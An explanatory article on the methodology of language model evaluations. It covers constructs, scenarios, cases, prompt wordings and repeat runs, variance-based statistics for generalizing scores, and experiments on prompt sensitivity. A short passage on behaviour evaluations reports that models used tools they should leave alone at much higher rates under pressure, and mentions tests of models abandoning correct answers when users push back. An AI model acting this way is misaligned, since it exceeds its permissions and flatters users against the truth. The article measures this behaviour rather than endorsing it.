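# Prompt variants, concrete cases and abstract scenarios in language model evaluations

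## From an abstract scenario to the text a model reads

A language model evaluation is a test in which an evaluator sends texts to a language model, scores the replies, and draws a conclusion about the model from the scores. Developers use evaluations to compare their models, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help somebody do harm. The conclusion is usually broad, such as that a model can help a beginner repair a faulty database query. But the model responds to a specific text, so somebody has to choose a particular query and write a particular request around it.

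Many choices therefore lie between the broad statement and any single reply, and most of them could have been made differently. Five terms distinguish these choices, from the most abstract to the most concrete: construct, scenario, case, prompt variant and repeat run. The database query can serve as the example for all five.

### The five levels in one example

The *construct* is the ability that an evaluation aims to measure. Here it could be the ability to correct faults in SQL, the language people use to query most databases. Whoever commissions or designs the evaluation chooses the construct, and so decides what the score is about. They could count a working query as enough, or also require the model to explain the faults to the beginner, and a model might do well at one and badly at the other. Designers often leave such questions open. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues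 (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test problems. They found that 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something with several rival definitions or no clear one. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that researchers tend to go straight from a vague concept to a test, writing down little about what the concept covers.

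A *scenario* is an abstract description of a task or situation that many concrete problems would fit. In one example, a beginner asks the model to repair a query that runs without an error but returns the wrong rows. This scenario specifies who is asking and what help they need, but not which database they have, what the query looks like or what is wrong with it. Benchmark designers usually write the scenario, sometimes with help from people who know the subject.

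A *case* is one fully specified problem that falls under the scenario. Benchmarks usually call it an item or an instance. Here are two cases.

Case A. A shop keeps its orders in a table. The column `shipped_on` stays empty until an order ships. This query should list the orders that have not shipped, and it returns nothing:

`SELECT id FROM orders WHERE shipped_on = NULL;`

Case B. The same shop wants a list of all its customers with the number of orders each has placed, including the customers with none. This query leaves those customers out:

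`SELECT c.name, COUNT(o.id) FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id GROUP BY c.id, c.name;`

The fix for case A is `IS NULL`, because SQL treats an empty value as unknown, and testing whether something equals an unknown value never returns true. The fix for case B is `LEFT JOIN`, because a plain `JOIN` keeps only customers with at least one matching order. A program can check either fix by running the repaired query on a small test database and comparing the rows. Both cases are easy by current standards, but they require different knowledge, so a model could repair one query and fail to repair the other.

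A benchmark's authors pick its cases from whatever sources are available. According to Bean and colleagues, 43.3% of benchmarks included problems their authors wrote by hand, 42.6% reused problems from older benchmarks, and 31.2% had a language model generate some (many did more than one). Only 17.1% drew any of their cases at random from a defined set of possibilities. The source of the cases can narrow the construct without anyone intending it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

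A *prompt variant* is one wording or format of a case, which should leave the task and its correct answer unchanged. Three variants of case A:

1. "The column shipped_on in my table stays empty until an order ships. This query should list the orders that have not shipped, but it returns no rows. Please correct it. `SELECT id FROM orders WHERE shipped_on = NULL;`"
2. "Correct the SQL query below. Expected result: all orders that have not shipped. Actual result: no rows. Note: shipped_on is empty until an order ships. Query: `SELECT id FROM orders WHERE shipped_on = NULL;`"
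3. "hi, trying to get a list of orders that haven't gone out yet and i get nothing back?? shipped_on is blank till they ship. can you fix this `SELECT id FROM orders WHERE shipped_on = NULL;`"

This choice often falls to the engineer who sets up the test, and it may get less thought than the others. The engineer typically writes a *template*, a reusable frame of instructions and layout, and a program inserts every case into it. A phrase that happens to confuse one model then affects that model's score on the whole benchmark. (How large such effects are is a matter for experiment.)

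Finally, a *repeat run* is another answer sampled from the same model with the same prompt. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so wording 1 may get a correct repair in one run and a wrong one in the next. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters, but setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. One reason is that the company hosting the model processes requests in batches, and the batching can affect the output, according to *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The number of repeat runs depends mostly on budget.

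Two cases in three wordings each, with ten runs per wording, give sixty scored answers but cover only two broken queries. Another thousand runs of wording 1 would add no information about joins. A known statistical method for weighing this kind of layered evidence is to split the variance by source.

### HELM: the scenario apart from the prompt

Language model evaluators have used a version of this separation since at least 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang et al., 2022) presented HELM, a large collection of tests used to compare 30 models. The paper defines each run of an evaluation by three choices. The scenario is what the evaluator wants the model to do. The "adaptation" is the procedure that gets the model to do it, in practice a way of prompting. The metric measures how good the results are.

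A HELM scenario is first defined abstractly, by a task, a domain and a language. The domain covers what kind of text is involved, who produced it and when. One example is question answering in English on present-day clinical notes written by doctors. To run a scenario, Liang and colleagues turn it into a list of instances, each with an input and a set of reference answers. Their worked example is an anatomy question from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The question asks for the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the instance lists four options with "homeostasis" marked as correct. The same instance can be turned into quite different texts for the model to read. Their "joint" strategy shows all four options together in one prompt, while their "separate" strategy presents each option to the model on its own.

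This improves on treating a benchmark and its prompt as one object, because it makes the prompt a choice that somebody has to make and write down. HELM tried only a few of the possible prompts. For all 30 models, Liang and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, and they acknowledged that many other procedures were possible. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), an analysis of HELM's results, reports about 65,000 examples across 16 core scenarios, with three prompts for each dataset.

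HELM also uses "scenario" for both the abstract description and the dataset that stands in for it, which the five levels keep apart. The two can differ widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* points out that some datasets share a scenario because earlier work had grouped them. Liang and colleagues aimed for a spread of tasks and, independently, a spread of domains, rather than every combination of the two. They accepted that this could miss important combinations, such as detecting toxic language in text by marginalised groups. A HELM score for question answering therefore measures performance on the particular datasets they chose.

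### What automated driving adds, and where the analogy breaks

Engineers who test automated cars have a more exact scheme for getting from a description to a test. Driving a car far enough to prove it safe would cost too much, so they deliberately vary the traffic situation instead. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three levels. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car following a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with quantities and gives each a range. The curve gets a range of radii, the lanes a range of widths, and both vehicles a range of positions along the lane. "Following" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. The engineer can also attach probabilities to the ranges,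 based on how often the values occur on real roads. A concrete scenario picks one value for every quantity, and it becomes a test case once the engineer adds the car's expected behaviour.

Much of this applies to language model evaluations. A functional scenario corresponds to a scenario in the sense used here, and a concrete scenario with its expected behaviour corresponds to a case with its correct answer. Language evaluations mostly lack the logical scenario in between, though they could define one for some of their content. For example, an evaluator could specify that the broken queries involve one to six tables and contain one or two faults from a list of twenty, and then draw cases at random. Readers would then know what range of cases the score averages over.

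Wordings can't be varied along a ready-made scale the way a curve radius can. A radius of 550 metres is halfway between 500 and 600, but no wording is halfway between wording 1 and wording 3. An evaluator can invent scales, such as politeness, length or the number of spelling mistakes, and vary the text along them. However, two requests that match on every such scale may still differ in ways that affect how a model responds, and nobody has a complete list of the scales.

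*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem among driving engineers, who applied the original definitions ambiguously. It also describes a further type, the abstract scenario, which sets logical constraints where a logical scenario sets ranges. Any situation that satisfies the constraints belongs to the abstract scenario. A computer can usually produce thousands of concrete scenarios from ranges in seconds, but with constraints it has to search for situations that satisfy them, and for some logics no general procedure can do this. Constraints work better for checking whether a given situation belongs.

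The set of acceptable wordings looks much like that second type. It is defined by a constraint, "any text that poses case A and gives nothing away". One can judge whether a particular text meets this constraint, but one can't draw a fair sample of the texts that do. The problem is harder for language than for traffic, because the driving constraint is a formula, while deciding whether a text "poses the same case" takes a judgement about meaning. The best automatic tools for making that judgement are themselves language models.

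### When a rewording becomes a new case

That judgement is harder than it looks. At one extreme, a few added words plainly change the task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) published the prompts from a pilot evaluation that included a meal-planning scenario. One prompt asks how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Others repeat the sentence and add that the meal is for a vegetarian, must cost under $50, or must take account of a nut allergy. The texts are nearly identical, but they are different cases because a good answer to one could be dangerous as an answer to another, and NIST does not present them as the same one.

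Case A gives less obvious examples. Suppose wording 1 also contained the sentence "I have checked that the table does contain orders that have not shipped." The correct repair would still be `IS NULL`, but the fault would be easier to find, because the result could no longer be empty simply because every order had shipped. It is unclear whether adding that sentence counts as a rewording.

Whether the change of tone alters the task depends on how answers are scored, which doesn't appear in the prompt. Wording 3 reads like a message from somebody in a hurry who may not know much SQL, so a helpful expert might explain more in reply. If a program scores the answer by running the query, the explanation makes no difference and the three wordings pose the same task. But if a grader scores how well the reply suits the person asking, wordings 2 and 3 have different best answers.

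Instructions about the answer format are probably the most common source of dispute. "Reply with the corrected query only" leaves a model no room to work through the problem in its reply. Requiring JSON, a strict data format, adds a second task. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured output, and they recommend testing formatting separately so that formatting failures aren't mistaken for reasoning failures. But there is also a good argument for specifying the format. If a program has to locate the query in the reply, a model that doesn't know the required format can solve the problem and still score zero. On that view, the format was already part of the task, and the instruction only states it.

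Checking that the correct answer stayed the same isn't enough to settle these disputes, as an example in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows. A model with some preference for red objects must choose the pot that holds more money. The red pot holds $100, and the blue pot holds $101 in one version and $200 in another. Blue is correct both times, but a slight preference for red is enough to get the $101 version wrong, while only a much stronger one would get the $200 version wrong. A better test is whether a competent person would give the same answer to both texts and need the same knowledge and steps to reach it. Adding the sentence about having checked the table keeps the answer the same but changes the steps, so it fails this test. Even this test relies on what is equally hard for a person, which may not be equally hard for a model.

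The label affects what a reader concludes from a difference in scores. If a model repairs the query under wording 1 but fails under wording 2, and the two are variants of one case, the model is unreliable. If they are separate cases, the scores may differ because one case is harder.

### Whether a model can, and whether it will

Everything so far has concerned capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it could do several things. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls them propensity evaluations. In the database example, a capability evaluation would check whether the model can find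 the repair, while a behaviour evaluation might check whether it sticks to the repair when the beginner insists that `= NULL` was right.

The same question set can be used to measure both capability and behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) measures capability as accuracy on 20 MMLU questions per subject. To measure behaviour, it reuses MMLU questions and adds a second step in which the user insists that a different option is correct, then counts how many initially correct answers the model abandons.

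The two kinds of evaluation also differ mathematically. A standard model of capability, from a branch of educational testing called item response theory, gives the probability of success on a case as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where θ is the ability of the test taker, b is the difficulty of the case, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that this can't be right for tendencies, where both too much and too little can cause failure. They offer a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The $30 option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. So they multiply two curves of the kind above, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and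 get a hill with a band of good values in the middle. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the ordinary capability formula comes back.

The choice of prompt differs greatly between capability and behaviour evaluations. In a capability evaluation, a wording that trips the model up may be a defect in the test, and an evaluator can reasonably look for a better one. Adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do is called *elicitation*. In a behaviour evaluation, the same search could manufacture the result, because the aim is usually to measure how often the behaviour occurs across the situations and wordings that real users produce. The rate can vary widely with the situation. *PropensityBench* (2025), a behaviour evaluation, measures how readily models use tools that they should leave alone. Models with low rates under standard tests, including OpenAI's o3 at 2.2% and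 o4-mini at 7.8%, showed rates of up to 59.3% under pressure. Such pressure changes the model's situation, so adding it makes a new case by the definitions above, even if it takes only a few words.

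## The statistics of sampling scenarios, cases and wordings

The amount of evidence in a set of answers also depends on whether a few added words make a new case or only a new wording. An evaluator usually learns more about query repair from ten answers about ten broken queries than from ten answers about one query. How much more depends on how widely the queries differ, which the evaluator can measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from a Stanford laboratory, gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. People report that number because they expect it to hold for other questions too, and almost never because they care about those particular 500.

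Psychologists and exam designers worked on this problem decades before language models existed, and most of the statistical methods below come from them. An experimenter who chooses forty words for a reading study has to justify generalizing to other words, and an examiner who sets three essay topics has to do the same for other topics.

### Fixed and random factors

A *factor* is anything that varies in a study, such as the people who take part or the words they read. Researchers treat a factor as *fixed* when their conclusion covers only the values they used, and as *random* when those values stand in for a larger set. A factor is fixed if somebody repeating the study would have to use the same values, and random if they could pick new ones. For example, somebody repeating a comparison of two models would need the same two models but could reasonably write new cases, so the model is a fixed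 factor and the case is a random one.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark accused his colleagues of a "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarises his argument. Psychologists treated their participants as random, because people react differently, but treated the words as fixed. Their tests could therefore show only that a result would hold for new people reading the same words, yet they drew conclusions about words in general. Clark argued that words have peculiarities too. He reanalysed an experiment in which people had seemed to recognise words with several meanings faster than other words. When he treated both people and words as random, that effect disappeared, and only the effect of word frequency remained reliable.

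Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often such tests give false positives. In extreme cases, tests that treated only one of the two factors as random gave them at least ten times as often as intended. If the intended rate were the customary 5%, that would be at least half of all experiments with no real effect. Clark's remedy, a test that allows for both factors, erred in the other direction when the words differed little from each other, giving false positives less often than intended.

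Barr and colleagues use a cat food example to explain the error of treating repeated measurements as independent. A manufacturer feeds cats two recipes for 28 days and records 56 meals. The cats eat more of recipe 2, and a simple test that treats the meals as 56 separate pieces of evidence gives p = 0.09, which is weak support, but the meals came from only seven cats. The manufacturer learns little about cats in general from another meal by the same cat, just as an evaluator learns little about other prompts from running the same prompt again.

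Researchers outside the study of language do this too. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most scientists would doubt a brain-imaging study that compared five very different people in one condition with five in another, yet many make essentially the same mistake with their stimuli. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* extends the criticism to tasks and research sites. Language model evaluators often sample thousands of cases but put them all into a single template, so they usually neglect variation in wording.

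### Generalizability theory

Exam designers need to know how many topics and graders make a score dependable. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out a method for this, generalizability theory, in a 1972 book. First, a G study (for "generalizability") estimates how much each factor contributes to the spread in scores. Then a D study (for "decision") uses those estimates to choose how many topics and graders the real exam should have. The method expresses each contribution as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because variances from independent sources add up.

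*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) uses a hypothetical writing test as an example. In the generalizability (G) study, every candidate writes on every topic, and every rater grades every text.

| Source of spread | Variance of a single grading | Variance of a mean over three topics and two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates differ in writing ability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Topics differ in difficulty | 0.06 | 0.02 |
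| Raters differ in strictness | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Candidates find different topics hard | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Raters favour different candidates | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Raters are stricter on different topics | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everything else | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Brennan gets the last column by dividing each variance that involves topics by the number of topics, and each variance that involves raters by the number of raters. The variance for ability stays at 0.25 because ability is what the exam is supposed to measure.

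If the examiner wants to know each candidate's actual level, everything below the first row is error. Those rows add up to 0.12, and the square root of that, 0.35, is the standard error. This is the typical distance between a candidate's score and their average over all possible topics and raters. If the examiner only wants to rank the candidates, a topic that is hard for everybody doesn't matter. Only the sources of error that affect candidates differently count, and the standard error drops to 0.30. For the same reason, ranking two models on the same cases is easier than establishing how good either one is.

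The variance components also show whether adding topics or adding raters would reduce error more. With four gradings per candidate, Brennan's numbers give a standard error of 0.38 when one rater grades four topics, but 0.50 when four raters grade one topic.

In a language model evaluation, the model corresponds to the candidate and the cases correspond to the topics. (Brennan calls the topics "prompts", but each one sets a different task, so they correspond to cases rather than wordings.) The evaluator first runs a pilot, which has to include at least two of everything it is meant to tell apart. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether wordings differ or the model is inconsistent, if each wording gets only one run, or separate the effect of a case from the effect of its wording, if each case has only one. Brennan recommends large samples of each factor, which make the estimates more stable,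 and a fully crossed design, in which every rater scores the responses to every topic. A crossed pilot lets the evaluator estimate the error for the widest range of later designs.

### A budget of 1,000 calls

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 calls to one model. They draw S scenarios at random, then C cases in each scenario, V wordings of each case, and R runs of each wording. The score of a single answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, splits into five parts:

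$$y_{scvr} = \mu + a_s + b_{sc} + w_{scv} + e_{scvr}$$

Here μ is the model's average over the whole target population, which the evaluator wants to know. The term *a* is how much easier or harder this scenario is for the model than the average scenario. Similarly, *b* compares the case with the average case in its scenario, and *w* compares the wording with the average wording of that case. The term *e* is the random variation of the particular run. Each of these four terms averages zero over the population, and their variances are s², c², v² and r², respectively.

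The average of n independent draws has 1/n of the variance of a single draw. The evaluator's average score contains S draws of *a*, SC draws of *b*, SCV draws of *w* and SCVR draws of *e*, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{s^2}{S} + \frac{c^2}{SC} + \frac{v^2}{SCV} + \frac{r^2}{SCVR}$$

More runs shrink only the last term. More scenarios shrink all four, because each new scenario brings new cases, wordings and runs with it.

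This example uses invented values of s² = 0.04, c² = 0.06, v² = 0.02 and r² = 0.10. Measured values differ from task to task. These add up to 0.22, the total variance of right-or-wrong scores when the average is about 67%. Here are three ways to divide the 1,000 calls.

| Scenarios × cases × wordings × runs | Scenario term | Case term | Wording term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
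| 10 × 10 × 10 × 1 | 0.00400 | 0.00060 | 0.00002 | 0.00010 | 6.9 points |
| 50 × 20 × 1 × 1 | 0.00080 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 | 0.00010 | 3.1 points |
| 1 × 10 × 100 × 1 | 0.04000 | 0.00600 | 0.00002 | 0.00010 | 21.5 points |

The scenario term is the largest in every row. If all 1,000 calls use one scenario, the score could easily be 20 points away from the model's true average. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number, would be only about 1.3 points, because answers from a single scenario contain no information about how much scenarios differ.

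If new scenarios and cases cost nothing, the best plan would be 1,000 scenarios with one case each, for a standard error of 1.5 points. In practice somebody has to write and check every case. Suppose the scenarios are already fixed, each case gets one wording, and writing a case costs as much as 20 calls. The evaluator then gets the smallest error for a given total cost with

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{20\,r^2}{c^2+v^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 0.10}{0.08}} = 5$$

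runs per case. Repeat runs are worth buying when cases are expensive. When the runs themselves are the expensive part, the best number falls back towards one.

These methods apply to averages. A claim about a model's best or worst wording needs different methods, because the highest and lowest scores depend on how many wordings the evaluator tried.

### A template shared by all the cases

The formula assumes that the evaluator writes new wording for each case. More often, all the cases share one template, so the template's phrasing shifts all 1,000 answers together.

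The evaluator can allow for this by adding a template effect with a variance of 0.0016, so that a typical template raises or lowers the whole score by 4 points. If the evaluator uses T templates equally often, the variance of the average grows by 0.0016/T. In the design with 50 scenarios of 20 cases, using a single template raises the standard error from 3.1 points to 5.1.

Adding more cases doesn't reduce the error from using a single template. Each answer reflects an effect specific to its case and a template shift shared by all the answers, and averaging cancels only the parts that differ. If a thousand numbers are all 4 too high, their average is also 4 too high. Even with infinitely many scenarios and cases, the standard error would stay at 4 points.

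Spreading ten templates evenly over the cases reduces it from 5.1 points to 3.4. Each scenario has 20 cases, so each template can cover two of them, and no scenario depends on a single template. The evaluator still makes 1,000 calls and only has to write nine more templates.

Brennan's writing test has the same feature. If the same two raters grade every text, the variance from raters who favour particular candidates stays at 0.02 when the number of topics doubles from three to six. With three topics, giving each topic its own pair of raters instead keeps the number of gradings per candidate at six but lowers the total error variance from 0.12 to 0.10.

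An evaluator who spreads the templates across the cases, however, learns little about any one template. Each template is used on only 100 cases, and no two templates share a case, so the difference between two templates has a standard error of 6 points, about as large as the difference itself is likely to be. To compare two templates, an evaluator should run both on the same 1,000 cases. This takes 2,000 calls, but the difficulty of the cases cancels out and the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.5 points.

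Such a comparison can be analysed with a mixed model, which is a regression that contains both fixed and random factors. Barr and colleagues warn that if the model lets cases differ in difficulty but assumes that the template shifts all of them equally, it can produce false positives at "catastrophically high" rates. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, a template helped on queries with joins and hurt on queries with dates. Readers of a report therefore need to know which effects the analyst allowed to vary, and across what, as well as the name of the method.

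A single grader, or a single author who writes every case, can shift all the scores, just as a single template can. This shift matters less in a ranking because it cancels out if it affects two models equally, though not if the template suits one model better than the other.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Every standard error so far belongs to a claim about the whole target population. An evaluator can also make a narrower claim by treating some factors as fixed, and the terms for those factors then drop out of the formula. For the three designs without the template effect, this gives:

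| What the claim covers | 10 × 10 × 10 × 1 | 50 × 20 × 1 × 1 | 1 × 10 × 100 × 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios in the target population | 6.9 | 3.1 | 21.5 |
| These scenarios, with any cases and wordings | 2.7 | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| These cases, in any wording | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| These exact prompts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last column the error falls from 21.5 points to 1.0 without any new answers, but the evaluator can then draw conclusions only about 1,000 particular texts, not about query repair in general. Brennan describes the same tradeoff for the writing test. Treating the essay topics as fixed raises the test's reliability from 0.74 to 0.88, out of a maximum of 1, but the examiner can then infer nothing about other topics.

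Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues apply this distinction to language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. NIST notes in an online summary, *New Report*, that evaluators often report one percentage and may not make clear which of the two they mean.

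Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. Suppose a model always answers the same 70 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 30. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%, with no uncertainty. The usual formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy but right for generalized accuracy, since another 100 questions of the same kind might have been easier or harder. Running the same 100 questions more times would not reduce this error.

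Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing between two such models would know which did better on those questions, but couldn't be confident which would do better on another set.

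They recommend a type of regression called a generalized linear mixed model. The simplest version for this purpose is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j$$

where p is the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly. This is the item response formula for capability with the steepness *a* set to 1. The ability θ is a fixed factor. The difficulties *b* are random, so the analyst assumes that they come from a common distribution and estimates how wide it is. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

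On simulated and real data, the regression gave estimates of generalized accuracy close to the plain averages, with narrower uncertainty intervals. This improvement requires more assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, and holds only if the regression fits the data. NIST adds that the method provides some ways to check the fit.

The regression also splits the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on repeats of the same question, and performance varied more from one question to another. The reverse was true on the fallacies task. The average score doesn't reveal this difference, but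 because of it, the next evaluation would benefit relatively more from new questions on the penguin task and from repeat runs on the fallacies task.

Evaluators who pick easy and hard cases by judgement may not get the spread of difficulty they intended. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers had assigned to a question was only weakly related to how hard it was for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the writers' labels may be wrong even for people.

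### Hierarchical models for small samples

Some evaluators can't afford anywhere near 1,000 answers. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute point out that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in model usage. Their software is meant to handle evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

Their method groups answers by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain. Estimating each domain separately gives erratic results where data are scarce, while combining all the answers hides the differences between domains. A hierarchical model uses partial pooling, a compromise that moves each domain's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the domain has fewer data.

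The invented variance components from the 1,000-call example illustrate this. Suppose the model averages 67% overall but 40% on one scenario, where it answered five cases once each. The chance variance of that scenario's average is (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.10)/5 = 0.036, nearly as large as the real variance between scenarios, 0.04. The scenario's own average therefore gets a weight of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.036), or 0.53, and the overall average gets the rest, which gives an estimate of 53%. With 50 cases, the weight would be 0.92 and the estimate 42%. HiBayES does the equivalent calculation on log-odds and also gives a range of plausible values.

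Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, close to the reasoning score because most of the questions tested reasoning. HiBayES estimated overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. That seems right for a claim about overall ability, because the sample contains only two domains, however many questions each has.

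The width of that interval also depends heavily on the *prior*, the analyst's assumptions, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible. Two domains provide almost no evidence about how much domains vary in general, so the estimate of that variation depends largely on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that critics often call priors subjective, and reply that a stated prior is at least open to challenge.

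With plenty of data, the choice of method may matter little. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were compared on thousands of questions, ordinary tests and the hierarchical model showed similar differences. There is a stronger case for using the hierarchical model when data are scarce and a decision depends on the result. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety threshold set at 25% correct answers. The risk is about the same at 24.9% and 25.1%, so a decision-maker needs to know how far the true value could plausibly be from the score.

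### The objection that nobody draws prompts at random

The formulas assume that the evaluator draws scenarios, cases and wordings at random from a defined population, which almost never happens. No list exists of all the ways to ask for help with a query. The review by Bean and colleagues showed that few benchmarks draw even their cases at random. A critic can therefore say that the standard error describes the uncertainty from random sampling that did not take place.

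Some psycholinguists made a similar objection to Clark. They argued that experimenters don't pick words at random and often match them carefully across conditions, which removes much of the bias that worried him. This is a good point about comparisons, since two models that answer identical cases are matched as closely as they could be. But matching doesn't help with a claim about how good one model is, because without a second set of scores, the difficulty of the cases doesn't cancel out.

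A critic who rejects the assumption that prompts are randomly sampled also has to offer an alternative. Treating the prompts as fixed avoids the assumption, but it only supports a claim about those prompts. An evaluator who then writes that the model "can repair database queries" is generalising again, without any estimate of the error. Yarkoni argues that this mismatch between sweeping verbal conclusions and narrow statistics is at the heart of many of psychology's problems. The critic's objection seems to be a stronger argument against broad conclusions than against standard errors.

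In generalizability theory, the investigator decides what the population is. In Brennan's example, one investigator might accept college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, while another is interested in high school teachers. Neither is wrong, and readers can judge which population is relevant to them. An evaluator could likewise define the population as "requests that a beginner might type in English". This makes the claim clearer, but it doesn't make the sample random. If one engineer writes all ten wordings, the wordings will probably resemble each other more than ten beginners' requests would, and the estimate of v² will be too low.

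A more thorough solution is to build a population that can be sampled at random. An evaluator can draw cases from the stated ranges of a logical scenario and wordings from a large collection of real requests. The standard error then has its ordinary meaning for that population. The evaluator still has to judge whether the population resembles future use.

The objection also matters less when the components are small. If fifty wordings, chosen to be as different as possible, all produce nearly the same score, the method of selecting wordings makes little difference. If the scores are far apart, a standard error from a convenience sample could be badly wrong.

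The calculated error could be too small or too large. Convenient samples are often too uniform, which makes it too small. But an evaluator who deliberately takes one case from each of twenty types of fault may do better than one who draws twenty cases at random, because a random draw can miss some types. The formula is more reliable for choosing between designs than for calculating the exact error of a finished evaluation. Fifty scenarios are preferable to one as long as scenarios differ substantially, which an evaluator can check with a small pilot.

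## Experiments that change only the wording or format

The 1,000-call example assumed that a typical template shifts the whole score by 4 points. Researchers who gave models the same cases in several wordings have reported differences ranging from less than 1 point to more than 90. Much of this variation comes from how they scored the answers and what they counted as a rewording.

A change of wording can affect a model's average score, its rank among other models, or its answers to single cases, and these don't always change together. If a model repairs 70 of 100 queries under each of two templates, its average is the same, but it may not have repaired the same 70 queries. If the second template instead lowers every model's average by 10 points, the ranking doesn't change.

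### The first large experiments

Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied superficial formatting, such as the number of spaces in a prompt. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reports that such changes moved scores by up to 76 percentage points. Extra spaces can hardly change what a question means, so the task almost certainly stayed the same. But 76 points is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much a typical model's score changes on a typical task.

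Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the task instructions. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks, about 6.5 million instances in total (an instance is one model answering one case in one wording). They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 200 new versions of the instructions for each of 25 of these tasks. It either rephrased the original directly or described the task first and wrote new instructions from that description.

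An annotator from the team read all of these roughly 5,000 paraphrases and discarded the incoherent or irrelevant ones. About 90% were kept for LMENTRY, a benchmark of simple language tasks such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, and 84% for BIG-Bench Hard. A second annotator independently read 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first on 95% for LMENTRY and 92% for BIG-Bench Hard. Because most paraphrases were acceptable, the two would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 for LMENTRY and 0.49 for BIG-Bench Hard, so the check was fairly dependable for the simple tasks and less so for the hard ones.

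The main experiment tested 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. Mizrahi and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the fifteen from BIG-Bench Hard. Performance differed by a statistically significant amount between wordings in 21 of these 25 tasks. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

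The same edit could also help one model and hurt another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. An evaluator can't correct for this by choosing the better wording, because neither wording is better for both models.

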